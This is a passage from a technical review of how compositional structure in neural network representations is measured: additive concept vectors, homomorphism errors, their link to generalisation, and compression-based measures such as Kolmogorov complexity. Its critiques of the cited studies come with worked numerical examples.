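Trager and colleagues studied CLIP's text vectors. The most detailed measurements of its image vectors come from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They compared several versions of CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without text. They used images that vary in known ways, such as those in dSprites, where shapes vary in orientation, size, colour and position.

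They find concept vectors by averaging, as Trager and colleagues do, and measure the fit by

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{squared distance from the additive prediction}}{\text{squared distance from the average vector}},$$

with both distances summed over all pictures. A score of 1 means that the vectors are exactly additive. Before computing it, they keep only the directions that linear classifiers use to read off the concepts, and rescale the vectors so that a few large directions do not dominate. The score therefore doesn't count other information in the vectors, such as details of lighting, as an error.

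The trained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on three data sets, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. So sums of concept vectors leave about half the variation unexplained, even in the directions most relevant to the concepts. Uselis and colleagues call this partial additivity, which seems fair. They computed the concept vectors from the same pictures they used for the score, so the score measures how well sums describe those pictures' vectors, rather than how well they predict the vectors of new pictures.

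They also checked whether different concepts use different directions. If so, changing a shape's colour should move its vector at right angles to the movement from changing its size, and the similarity between the two movements would be zero. In trained networks the average similarity was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained one. For two changes within the same concept it was about 0.54.

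### Different kinds of modifier

Most of these studies use one operator for all their data. Mohr and colleagues allow a different operator for each type of noun phrase and define ε as that operator's largest error. But they don't fit any operators or report a value of ε. Instead, they infer how well a network supports each type from its ability to find paraphrases.

They fine-tuned a sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and of terms with their definitions. The main version also learned to reject altered definitions, such as ones with "not" inserted. For each phrase, the encoder ranked 4,000 candidate paraphrases by cosine similarity. The table gives the share of phrases for which the correct paraphrase came first.

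| Type | Example | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | 0.332 | 0.403 |
| Subsective | large ant | 0.229 | 0.279 |
| Relational | electric car | 0.356 | 0.194 |
| Modal | alleged thief | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| Privative | toy gun | 0.065 | 0.070 |

The overall share hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so an average would have hidden both the gains and the losses. Mohr and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. From synonyms and definitions, the encoder learns which expressions refer to the same things, but it doesn't learn the unstated relation in "electric car", that electricity powers the car.

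That is probably only part of the explanation. Another version trained on the same pairs without the altered definitions scored 0.271 on relational phrases, about half the loss. It also combined the network's layers differently, so we can't tell which change caused the difference. Each version had only one training run.

Retrieval is also a poor substitute for ε. An encoder that represented every phrase as the exact sum of its word vectors would have an ε of zero for all five types, but it could still place "toy gun" far from "something that looks like a gun but is not a gun". Some of the recorded errors are also reasonable answers. For "dirty temple", the fine-tuned encoder ranked "filthy temple" first, but only "not clean temple" counted as correct.

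### Do the theorems explain the pattern?

Mohr and colleagues offer seven theorems in support of their account. The first, Theorem D.1, assumes that expressions with the same meaning have vectors within a distance δ of each other. It concludes that some operator predicts phrases of a given type with an error no larger than the smallest achievable error, which is true by definition. In the proof, they add that this smallest error is at most δ.

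The operator in the proof is a lookup table, so as before it normally has no error, even for random vectors. If two phrases have the same part vectors but different meanings, the assumption about synonyms does not limit the distance between their phrase vectors, so the bound can fail. The theorem also cannot explain why "electric car" is harder than "red car", because a table can store both.

By another theorem, the error ε should be smaller for types of phrase that stay close to their noun, such as "red car", than for types that don't, such as "toy gun", which isn't a gun. In the proof sketch, the error increases from intersective to subsective, relational, modal and privative phrases. Before fine-tuning, however, relational phrases had the best retrieval of the five. Either retrieval doesn't track ε or the predicted order is wrong for this encoder.

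A related theorem concerns only privative phrases. If "toy gun" and real guns must both be close to "gun", then "toy gun" cannot be far from real guns. This is correct, but the problem comes from using a single measure of similarity, not from composition. An operator like the earlier matrix for "fake" can handle such phrases without error, and a later step can separately extract how dangerous the gun is and how dangerous it looks.

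The experiments conflict with an assumption of the theorem about layers. Under the theorem, different ways of averaging the layers give nearly the same vector if every layer is close to the last one, which Mohr and colleagues call the concentration of meaning in the final layer. If the layers were nearly identical, the earlier ones would work almost as well as the last. But in the original encoder, averaging the last four layers instead of using only the final one lowered the share of definitions found in the top ten from 0.552 to 0.392.

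The remaining three are less specific. One is that synonym pairs do not determine how an encoder composes phrases, which supports the call for other training data but does not predict which types will be affected. Another is that fine-tuning rearranges a space with a fixed number of dimensions. The last is that errors grow with the amount of information a type needs but the training omits, though the proof requires a bound that is left to future work.

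### Which of these errors can we compare?

The studies differ in what they fit as well as in what they measure.

| Study | Vectors of the parts | Operators | Tested on combinations left out of the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas | Fitted | Addition | No |
| Liu and Neubig | From the network | Copying, addition, affine, small network | Yes |
| Trager and colleagues | Fitted | Addition | No |
| Nagar and colleagues | From the network | Addition, product, linear, small network and others | Addition needs no fit; yes for the small network |
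| Guo and colleagues | Fitted | Addition | Yes |
| Xue and colleagues | Fitted | Addition | Yes |
| Uselis and colleagues | Fitted | Addition | Not for R² |
| Mohr and colleagues | None | None | No operator to test |

Raw cosines are not comparable across networks, or even across layers of one network. Fine-tuning can also change what a given cosine means. In Mohr and colleagues' encoder, it lowered the average cosine between random texts from 0.126 to 0.012.

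Ratios to a baseline are better for comparing networks. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so a ratio of cosine distances is roughly on the same scale as 1 − R². On that scale, Guo and colleagues' sentence vectors have an error of 0.35 to 0.44, CLAP's sound vectors about 0.45, and the image encoders 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity of these errors is suggestive, but the first two results are averages over many inputs and the third comes from a selected set of directions. CLAP's ratio rises from 0.45 to about 0.85 when the baseline is label overlap instead of shuffled labels, so the choice of baseline makes more difference than the choice among these networks.

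Richer operators have rarely been tested on equal terms with simpler ones. Ridge regression clearly beat addition on compound words, but no study in this group compared it with the same map fitted to scrambled compounds. The commutative operators also had an easy task, because sets of concepts and sounds have no order.

None of the eight studies measures how errors grow with depth. Liu and Neubig use deep trees, but at every step they take the vectors of the immediate parts from the network, so errors never accumulate. The others combine two words or add a short list of attributes. We therefore cannot tell from these studies whether the errors in a long sentence cancel, add up or disappear through rounding.

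## Does a smaller error mean better generalisation to new combinations?

People measure these errors largely because they hope to predict how a network will handle combinations missing from its training data. In the ideal case, the prediction is certain. Suppose a network represents each number word by its value and each sum by adding the values of its parts. The representations of the primitives and the operator determine a homomorphism for every expression, so the vector for "seven plus eight" has to be 15 even if that phrase never occurred in training. If a later part of the network can turn any such value into the right answer, it will get this sum right too.

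Suppose we know only that the equation holds for the other 99 pairs of digits. Addition fits them without error, but so does an operator that adds every pair except 7 and 8, for which it returns 400. If we allow both operators, we can't use zero error on the 99 pairs to predict the result for 7 and 8. The lookup table behind the first theorem of Mohr and colleagues has the same weakness.

Allowing only addition gives us a definite prediction, but the network's own vector may not match it. For colours and shapes, the prediction is

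$$v(\text{blue square}) \approx v(\text{blue circle})+v(\text{red square})-v(\text{red circle}).$$

Any three vectors on the right fit addition perfectly, so their zero error is no evidence about where the network will put "blue square". With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to predict the other 81, but those 19 always fit too, so only further combinations test the operator. If 60 combinations fit, 41 of them count as evidence, and it is reasonable to expect the remaining 40 to fit as well. This is still an extrapolation, especially if the network was trained on the 60 and not on the 40. Guo, Xue and their colleagues left some combinations out of the fit, but the networks may have been trained on them.

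The rest of the network also has to use the new vector correctly. Suppose a classifier decides between red and blue by checking which side of a boundary a vector is on. An error of 0.5 can't change the answer if the predicted vector is on the correct side and 1 away from the boundary, but it can if the vector is only 0.1 away. If every input has the same vector, the error is zero, but no classifier can tell the inputs apart.

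### Codes invented for a game

Andreas tested the link in 2019 with pairs of networks that had to invent a code. A speaker network received two objects, each with two attributes such as colour and shape, and sent a short string of characters. A listener network then had to name the attributes of both objects. The pair earned a reward of 1 for a perfect answer and partial credit for a partly correct one. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks from different random starting points, each time holding out a third of the possible object pairs.

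Addition would not preserve which colour goes with which shape, so Andreas used the operator Ax + By and fitted the matrices A and B along with the primitives. The matrices could move characters to different positions in the string but could not turn one character into another.

Codes with a lower TRE tended to have a smaller gap between training and test reward (r = 0.50), but also a lower reward (r = 0.57). A speaker that always sends the same message helps to explain both results. Its TRE is zero, because we can give every attribute that message and let the operator average its inputs. The listener can only guess, so the reward is poor, but it is about equally poor for familiar and new objects, which makes the gap small. Constant messages are not the whole explanation, because among runs with a reward above 0.5 on the held-out objects, TRE still correlated with both the gap (r = 0.6) and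 the reward (r = 0.38).

Some codes with a high TRE also generalised as well as codes with a low one. Andreas compares two of them:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| TRE | 4.30 | 2.96 |
| Training reward | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Test reward | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Neither code is very good. In code A, for example, a red circle with a blue circle has the same message as a red circle with a blue square. So a low TRE was neither necessary for generalisation in this game nor enough to make a code useful.

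### Noise words in small transformers

An and Du report a closer connection. They trained small transformers to turn commands such as "jump twice then walk" into sequences of actions, and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 primitives. In most experiments, the training commands had only two. This tests generalisation to longer commands more than to pairs missing from training, so a network could compose every short command correctly and still fail the test because errors accumulate.

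In the main experiment, the training commands contained up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo" and "bar", inserted at random places, while the test commands had none. As the number of inserted words increased, the modifier error (for phrases like "jump twice") rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A quadratic curve relating average accuracy to average error has an R² of 0.73, and a cubic curve fits no better.

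The R² of 0.73 comes from average accuracies that span only five percentage points. Noise also changed both the error and accuracy, so anything else that rises steadily with noise, such as the length of the training commands, would correlate with accuracy too. The error for sequences like "look then walk" hardly changed, which is surprising if these errors explain accuracy, because a test command with 5 to 12 primitives depends heavily on "then".

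Two other experiments provide little further evidence. Changing the number of layers from one to ten had almost no effect on error or accuracy. Networks trained on commands with a single primitive had larger modifier errors than those trained on two or more (0.015–0.018, against 0.005–0.007) and lower accuracy (35–47%, against 40–60%). But commands with one primitive don't contain "then", so these networks had no chance to learn a word that appears in every test command.

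An and Du then added the modifier error at two layers to the training objective as a penalty. Both errors were lower and accuracy was higher (p = 0.023) than in networks trained from the same five random seeds without the penalty. They call the improvement consistent but modest.

### What the homomorphism error can reflect

We can learn little about the network from the sequence error, because An and Du define a phrase's vector as the average of its parts' vectors and give the operator both parts. The modifier error has the same kind of target, but this error can depend on the network.

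For "jump twice", the measured error uses an operator that receives only the vector for "jump". Writing h for the network's vector of a word in its context, the target is

$$\tfrac12 h_{\text{jump}}+\tfrac12 h_{\text{twice}}.$$

The operator can supply the first half exactly. Its best guess for the second half is the average vector that "twice" has after that particular "jump". The smallest possible mean squared error is therefore

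$$\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Var}(h_{\text{twice}}\mid h_{\text{jump}}),$$

which is a quarter of the variance in "twice" that "jump" does not explain, averaged over the numbers in the vector. For example, suppose "jump" always has the same vector and one number in the vector for "twice" is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. That number has a variance of 1. The best prediction for its share of the target is ½, the true share is 0 or 1, and the squared error is always ¼.

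The modifier error measures how well one word's vector can be predicted from its neighbour's, not how well the network composes. A network that never passed information between words would give "twice" the same vector every time, so its modifier error would be zero even though it could not combine "twice" with the word next to it.

In a transformer, the vector for "twice" depends on its position and on the words before it. Noise words make both more varied, so this vector probably becomes harder to predict from the vector for "jump", even if the network carries out every command correctly. The sequence error is affected much less, because the operator receives both of the vectors it has to average. The modifier error would therefore rise with noise while the sequence error stayed almost flat, which matches the reported pattern. An and Du conclude instead that noise mainly disrupts modifiers.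 To rule out the simpler explanation, they could measure the same errors in an untrained network that reads the same noisy commands.

The penalty has a different problem. In training, its operator receives both "jump" and "twice", and once it has learned to average them, the penalty is zero and no longer affects the network. Until then, the network can reduce the penalty by making its vectors smaller or less varied, which might well help it ignore noise. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty improved accuracy, but not that it did so by improving composition. A useful control would apply the same penalty to words from unrelated commands.

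### Calculating the effect of an error

In one simplified setting, we can calculate how much an error harms generalisation. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models, which keep the vectors fixed and learn only how to weight the numbers in them. When many sets of weights fit the training data, training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

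One way to meet this condition is to give each vector a slot for every possible part and another for every possible pair. The input (3, 4) then activates the slot for a first 3, the slot for a second 4 and the slot for that pair. The first two slots are additive, and the pair slot is the additive error. On a training input, the model's answer is

$$f_1(3)+f_2(4)+f_{12}(3,4).$$

If (3, 4) never occurs in training, its pair slot is never active, so the weight on that slot stays at zero. The model can only add the values for 3 and 4. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove this for all representations that satisfy their condition. When an input has more than two parts, the model also adds a value for each smaller combination of those parts that occurred in training.

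Suppose a model learns to add whole numbers from −4 to 4 by training only on the 17 pairs that contain a zero. Let each part slot contribute two fifths of a vector's squared length and the pair slot one fifth. To fit 3 + 0 = 3, the model assigns 2 to the part 3 and 1 to the pair (3, 0), because splitting the total keeps the weights small. For the unseen pair (3, 3), it therefore outputs 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 6.

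For tasks of this kind, the model multiplies the correct answer to every new sum by

$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S},$$

where S is the share of each part slot and p is how many numbers occur in training with every other number. Here S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is ⅔. Removing the pair slots raises S to ½ and m to 1, which makes every new answer correct. In this setting, a smaller additive error does mean better generalisation. But more training data also helps. If 0, 1 and −1 all occur with every other number, m rises to 6/7 although the vectors and their error are unchanged.

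Other tasks defeat these models however small the error is. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model must give a positive answer for two members of the same group and a negative one otherwise. If the four pairs below are all new, the model can only add, so

$$f(A,B)+f(D,E)=f(A,E)+f(D,B).$$

The left side should be positive and the right side negative. The model therefore cannot infer from other pairs that A and B belong together, even if its vectors are exactly additive.

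Training data can also favour a shortcut. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context cue determines which of two features decides the answer. In the hardest version, the cue alone predicts two thirds of the training answers. The models got either all the new cases right or all of them wrong, depending on their depth and the kind of nonlinearity. Those that failed had relied on the cue.

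Deep networks behaved similarly. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks to add the values assigned to two handwritten digits. On new pairs the answers were too close to zero, as the formula predicts. The answers improved when training included more pairs and when the digits were further apart in the image, which made the internal vectors more additive. Two other types of network gave similar but noisier results with photographs. On the hardest context task, all three types of network did worse than chance.

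### How many combinations does a network need to see?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that if a vision model's image vectors are exactly additive and the concept vectors are as independent as possible, two combinations per concept value are enough to train a linear classifier that gets all the others right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100.

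The 20 combinations also have to be linked by shared colours and shapes. Suppose half the colours occur only with half the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes. A classifier can then use shape to decide which group an image's colour belongs to. It will be right on every training image but may be wrong when a colour from one group occurs with a shape from the other.

The networks trained from scratch needed far more than this. With three values per concept and two combinations of each, accuracy was almost perfect on familiar combinations, but for handwritten digits it dropped by about 78% on new ones. In a related test, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% when the networks were trained on four times as many images of the same combinations. Training on more combinations helped much more. When training covered over three quarters of the combinations, R² under addition exceeded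 0.8, and accuracy on new combinations was above 90% for most data sets.

At intermediate coverage, a classifier trained on examples of every combination could read both concepts perfectly from the network's vectors, but the network's own accuracy on new combinations was only 60–80%. The vectors for new combinations contained the information, but a readout trained on the familiar combinations could not always extract it.

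These results fit the idea that additive vectors help generalisation, but they don't show that we can predict it from familiar combinations alone. Uselis and colleagues calculated R² from all the combinations, including the new ones, so a high score already means that the vectors for new combinations are roughly additive. Training on more combinations may also have improved R² and accuracy independently. They chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which somewhat inflates the accuracies.

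In a 2026 study, Uselis and colleagues compared pretrained image encoders. They trained linear classifiers on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on a different tenth. On all three data sets, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the new combinations, and an untrained network scored low on both measures. The trend persisted when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%. This is better evidence than a comparison across noise levels, because it covers many different networks. However, some other property of the better encoders might raise both scores.

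### Is additivity necessary?

Uselis and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions generalisation requires additive vectors. They assume that each concept has two values and that gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each concept. They also require the classifiers to get every combination right and assign the same probabilities, whichever permitted set of combinations they are trained on. It follows that the vectors are exactly additive and that changes in different concepts are at right angles. Conversely, vectors with these properties guarantee generalisation in this setting.

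The requirement that every permitted training set must work is a strong one. Consider these vectors:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| blue | (−1, 1) | (−3, −2) |

Addition predicts (−1, −1) for "blue square" from the other three vectors, which is about 2.2 away from its actual vector, (−3, −2). Widest-margin classifiers trained on those three vectors still correctly classify the actual vector as blue and as a square. The boundary between red and blue is where the first number is zero, the boundary between circles and squares is where the second number is zero, and (−3, −2) is on the correct side of both.

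If we leave out "blue circle" instead, the only blue example is far away at (−3, −2). The widest-margin boundary moves towards it and tilts, and the classifier misclassifies the blue circle as red. A classifier can therefore generalise well from one training set despite a large additive error, but the guarantee for all training sets no longer holds. The theorem requires exact additivity and gives no threshold for how much error a network can have before generalisation starts to fail.

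Structures other than addition can also support new combinations. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow concepts to interact in more complex ways. They break high-level concepts into simpler ones that can recombine in similar contexts, and prove that a model can recover this hierarchy from data such as images with captions. A network could therefore compose regularly at the lower level even if the vectors for high-level concepts have a large additive error.

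*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) compares three models of charged particles on new mixtures of familiar charges. An unstructured model scored 0.47, no better than chance. A model that applied one learned law to every particle, without separating out the effect of charge, scored 0.90, and a model that did separate it scored 0.98. So the second model handled new combinations fairly well without the full structure. But when the test reversed the sign of a charge, taking it outside the range seen in training, only the third model passed. A homomorphism determines the meaning of a new combination only once its primitives have meanings, and the reversed charge was in effect a new primitive for the second model.

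## Can compositionality be measured when the syntax is not given?

Every measure so far depends on someone deciding what the parts are. Andreas's measure requires a derivation tree for every input, Liu and Neubig used parsed text, and Guo and colleagues used labels such as "genre". The same vectors can give a different result if the parts are chosen differently.

Suppose the four additive vectors from earlier represent objects in a game where red circles and blue squares are safe, while blue circles and red squares are dangerous. Each object then has two descriptions.

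| Vector | Colour and shape | Safety and shape |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | red circle | safe circle |
| (3, 2) | red square | dangerous square |
| (1, 0) | blue circle | dangerous circle |
| (3, 0) | blue square | safe square |

With colour and shape, the TRE under addition is zero. With safety and shape, it would be zero only if the vectors for "safe circle" and "dangerous square" had the same sum as the other two. The sums are (4, 4) and (4, 0), so the TRE is 1, which is large given that each vector is only 1.41 from the centre of the four.

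Neither description is wrong, and a network trained to play the game might well represent safety instead of colour. The scrambled network from earlier is nearly additive in colour and safety, with an error of 0.1, but it is not additive in colour and shape.

We could try every description and keep the best, but this is practical only for small sets of objects. There are only three ways to describe four objects with two two-valued attributes, but more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways to describe 100 objects with two ten-valued attributes. Giving each object a single word of its own also always satisfies the homomorphism equation, but only trivially, because no object then has parts.

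### Factoring through a syntax

Duneau's 2025 framework makes the dependence on syntax explicit. A syntax e maps each text to its parse, and a model M maps each text to an answer. The model is semantically compositional relative to e if some structure-preserving map g from parses to answers gives

$$M(\text{text}) = g(e(\text{text}))$$

for every text. Nobody has to find g, so a neural network can qualify even if nothing inside it looks like a parse. Syntactic compositionality is stricter and requires an explicit g.

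If e maps each text to a single symbol, every model counts as compositional, because g can be a lookup table. Duneau accepts that compositionality is not an interesting property when the syntax has no interesting structure. A richer syntax helps because g must also give consistent meanings to fragments. But as in Dever's result, those meanings can carry hidden information, so we must also limit the possible meanings.

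A syntax can also have too many symbols. Suppose "is green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometer range" describe the same things. Mary may believe that grass is green without believing that it reflects light in that range. We can restore compositionality by adding a separate symbol for what "green" means to Mary, but we would then need more symbols for other believers and other words. Duneau makes a similar point about idioms, where adding a new symbol for each exception "artificially bloats the syntax".

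Duneau's practical test assumes that the correct answers factor through a chosen syntax. It compares a model's accuracy on one set of texts with its accuracy on other texts that the syntax builds from the same pieces. If accuracy drops by at most ε, the model is ε-compositional. A model that guesses on both sets has no drop, so for yes-or-no questions Duneau also scores the model by multiplying the first accuracy by one minus twice the drop. A fall from 90% to 80% gives a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

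Duneau used the test to compare quantum circuits with neural networks on questions about short stories. The two kinds of model scored within 5% of each other on longer stories and on synonyms, but differed by at least 10% on new combinations. These results still depend on a syntax chosen in advance.

### Letting compression choose the parts

Extra symbols make a syntax longer, and we can measure that length. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, use this length to choose the syntax. They first set out the theory in October 2024, in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*.

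The theory relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list itself. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

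Let Z be a list of vectors, rounded to finite precision. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and their colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z has four components.

1. The language p gives the probability of each possible sentence. Describing it takes K(p) bits.
2. The sentences W describe the vectors, one sentence for each. An ideal code uses −log₂ p(w) bits for a sentence w, so a sentence with probability ⅛ takes three bits. The total is K(W|p).
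3. The semantics f is a function that turns each sentence into a predicted vector. Describing it takes K(f) bits.
4. The corrections turn the predictions into the actual vectors. Larger errors take more bits, and the total is K(Z|W, f).

The length of the program is the sum of the four, and the shortest program has length

$$K(Z)=\min_{p,\,W,\,f}\big[K(p)+K(W|p)+K(f)+K(Z|W,f)\big].$$

The "sentences" are strings of arbitrary symbols, not English. They are chosen together with the language and the semantics to make the program as short as possible, so the parts are derived from the vectors and a researcher doesn't have to supply them.

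Once the sentences are known, only the semantics and the corrections remain, so K(Z|W) = K(f) + K(Z|W, f). The compositionality of Z is the ratio

$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z|W)}=1+\frac{K(p)+K(W|p)}{K(f)+K(Z|W,f)}.$$

The second form, which is our rearrangement, shows that C is high when it takes many bits to specify which sentence goes with each vector but few bits to interpret the sentences. If the sentences are given, as with English captions, we replace W with those sentences, Wᴸ, and get Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z)/K(Z|Wᴸ).

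Arbitrary semantics lower the ratio because they require a lookup table with an entry for every sentence. If a language contains every sentence of M words from a vocabulary of V words, that table has Vᴹ entries, while a table with one vector per word has only V. With a ten-word vocabulary and five-word sentences, the sentence table has 100,000 entries and the word table has 10.

We can calculate C for a smaller case. Suppose two-word sentences from a ten-word vocabulary describe 1,000 vectors of 80 bits each. If the 100 possible sentences are equally likely, each takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. We assume there are no errors to correct and ignore small constant terms.

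| Representation | Bits for sentences | Bits for semantics | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two word vectors side by side | 6,644 | 10 × 40 = 400 | 17.6 |
| The same, with one idiom | 6,644 | 400 + 80 + 7 = 487 | 14.6 |
| An unrelated vector for each sentence | 6,644 | 100 × 80 = 8,000 | 1.8 |
| The same vector every time | 0 | 80 | 1 |

The last two rows show the maps that satisfy the homomorphism equation automatically. Here the lookup table gets a low score because it is long, and the constant map gets the lowest possible score because its vectors are all the same, so no sentences are needed to tell them apart. An idiom adds one entry, which lowers the score but does not make the representation fail.

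Giving every vector its own word no longer helps, because a hundred-word vocabulary needs the same 8,000-bit table as the third row. Using the wrong pair of attributes lengthens the program for the same reason. If vectors are regular in colour and shape but not in safety and shape, then with enough objects the shortest program will use colour and shape.

### Testing the ratio

In the first experiments, the researchers generated the vectors themselves, so they could calculate the terms instead of estimating them. They sampled 1,000 sentences of 16 words from a ten-word vocabulary, looked up a short vector for each word, and joined these into a vector of 64 numbers with a little noise. In other versions they looked up vectors for chunks of several words. We calculate from their formulas and settings that C is about 1.41 for single words, 1.39 for two-word chunks and 1.03 for four-word chunks,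 whose lookup tables have 10, 100 and 10,000 entries respectively.

C also rose with sentence length when the total vector size was fixed, and fell as the word vectors became longer. It was highest for medium-sized vocabularies, because a small vocabulary can express little and a large one needs a large table. Like C, topographic similarity fell as the chunks became longer, but it moved in the opposite direction from C when sentence length or word vector length changed. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* counts this against topographic similarity, which is fair if we share the intuition that longer sentences make these representations more compositional.

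Another set of vectors came from small grammars, with a separate matrix for each rule. Each vector had ten numbers, so each new rule added a matrix of 200 numbers. As expected, C was lower for grammars with more rules. Topographic similarity followed this trend only loosely. Because the researchers already knew the language and the semantics in all these tests, the results show that the ratio matches certain intuitions, but not that anyone can recover a hidden language from vectors.

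The calculations use the program that generated the vectors, which is not always the shortest one. A thousand sentences contain only 4,000 four-word chunks, so a shorter program could leave out at least 6,000 of the 10,000 entries.

The ratio also depends on the amount of data. For each new vector we have to describe another sentence and another correction, but we describe the semantics only once. With a million vectors instead of a thousand, we get a C of 1.41 for both single words and four-word chunks. A large enough sample therefore hides the difference between simple and arbitrary semantics, unless the vocabulary or the sentences grow as well, so scores are comparable only at the same sample size.

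The second experiment used codes invented by a speaker network and a listener network. The objects had two attributes with eight values each, and the messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. In some runs, the researchers periodically reset the networks and trained the new ones on messages from the previous generation. Earlier studies had found that this procedure, called iterated learning, produces more compositional codes.

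To estimate K(Z|Wᴸ), the researchers used prequential coding. They trained a network on the message-object pairs seen so far, used its predictions to encode the next objects, and added up the bits. A regular code takes few bits because the network soon learns to predict the objects well. Without iterated learning, Cᴸ was 1, which they describe as the lowest possible score and interpret as an entirely arbitrary code. With iterated learning, it was higher. Topographic similarity ranked the two cases in the same order, but they argue that only Cᴸ has values that can be interpreted on their own.

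*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) gives a counting argument that helps to interpret these scores. A code that gives every object a different short string generally needs a full table, whereas a compositional code needs only one small table per attribute. For the 64 objects here, the full table takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits and the two small tables take 16 × 3 = 48 bits, so a perfectly regular code could score about 8.

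The score of 1 is less meaningful than it seems, because the 384-bit numerator counts each object once, while the data contained 50 messages for each object. Listing the objects in all 3,200 pairs would take 19,200 bits, which would make every score 50 times as high but would not change the ranking of the two kinds of code.

In the third experiment, the researchers translated 414,010 English image captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They used the vectors that a multilingual embedding network produced for the translations as the meanings. They assumed that K(Z) was the same for every language instead of estimating it, so they could compare only relative scores. The four languages scored almost the same, with Japanese slightly ahead. Topographic similarity was close to zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese.

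The researchers take this as evidence that languages are about equally compositional. We think the evidence is weak. For the prequential coding, they kept the embedding network's word vectors, reset its other weights and trained it to reproduce its original output. The score therefore reflects how quickly that network relearns its own function from each language. They acknowledge that the translations and embeddings may be better for some languages than for others, and that the vectors probably miss part of what people understand.

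### Can anyone find the shortest program?

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no general procedure can find the shortest program for every object. Compression gives only upper bounds, and a ratio of two upper bounds may be too high or too low. In the two experiments with trained networks, the researchers supplied the sentences and estimated Cᴸ. They did not estimate C, the version that needs no given syntax, for any trained network.

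They do sketch a method in which one network would write a sentence for each vector, a second would turn the sentence back into a vector, and a third would learn how probable each sentence is. They warn that such a system is difficult to train, and that the result could depend on the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data. They also concede that methods restricted to linear semantics may be more stable, but they reply that an abstract definition lets researchers build many estimators that balance flexibility and stability differently.

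Other measures of complexity are easier to estimate. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2025) uses intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies. The intrinsic dimension of a language model's vectors reflected how compositional the data set was, and this relationship developed during training. However, this result concerns the compositionality of the data, not of the map from sentences to vectors.

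We also have our own objection to the definition of C, which applies even if we could compute it. Take the unrelated vectors in the third row of the table, and let each sentence spell out all 80 bits of its vector. Describing the language by listing its 100 strings takes 8,000 bits. Each sentence still takes 6.64 bits, because there are only 100 to choose from, and the semantics just copy the sentence.

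This program is nearly the same length as the original, because the table has only moved from the semantics to the language. But if copying takes 20 bits, C is over 700 instead of 1.8. The definition uses whichever program is shorter, so a difference of a few bits could determine which score the language gets.

We can prevent this by limiting the length of the sentences or the complexity of the language. The paper describes the sentences as short, but its formula does not require them to be. If we added a limit, the score would depend on which one we chose, much as TRE depends on the operator class. Cᴸ avoids this problem because its sentences are fixed.

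A simple semantics also need not follow a derivation tree. For example, a short program can compute the number of digits in a sum from its number words, although digit count is not a homomorphism. Elmoznino and colleagues want this generality because it lets them avoid choosing a form of composition in advance. But it means their ratio measures something closer to global compositionality, with a penalty for long instructions.

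A short program also doesn't guarantee that a learner can predict new cases. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a huge table of unrelated-looking vectors from a short program and a starting number. The table has a low Kolmogorov complexity, but a network trained on half of it would probably learn nothing about the other half. The researchers expected representations with a high C to generalise better to new combinations, but had not tested this.

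### Structure that appears when parts combine

A follow-up by Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, takes a different approach. It applies to any string x, such as a computer program or an encoded image, and has no separate expressions and meanings. The shortest description of x has two parts, a model mₓ that captures its regularities and a remainder that the model cannot compress. If x consists of a followed by b, the new compositional structure is

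$$K(m_x\,|\,m_a,\,m_b),$$

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole, given the models of the parts.

Suppose the same block of code occurs once in each half of a program. Turning the block into a reusable function isn't useful within either half, but it is useful in the whole program, so the model of the whole contains a function that neither half's model has. If the halves are unrelated, the model of the whole just combines their models, and the score is close to zero. The score is also close to zero if both halves already use the same functions.

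The score measures where shared structure first becomes useful, not whether the parts determine the whole, as a homomorphism requires. Suppose a model of a long list of sums and their values already contains the ten word values and addition. More sums then add no new structure, although the language of sums is perfectly compositional.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the idea by evolving strings of 128 symbols for 2,000 generations. They rewarded some populations for new structure at five scales and others for total structure. The first group's strings had grammars with more nested levels but fewer and shorter rules. This suggests that the score measures something other than total complexity. They have not yet shown that the scores stay stable with a different compression method.

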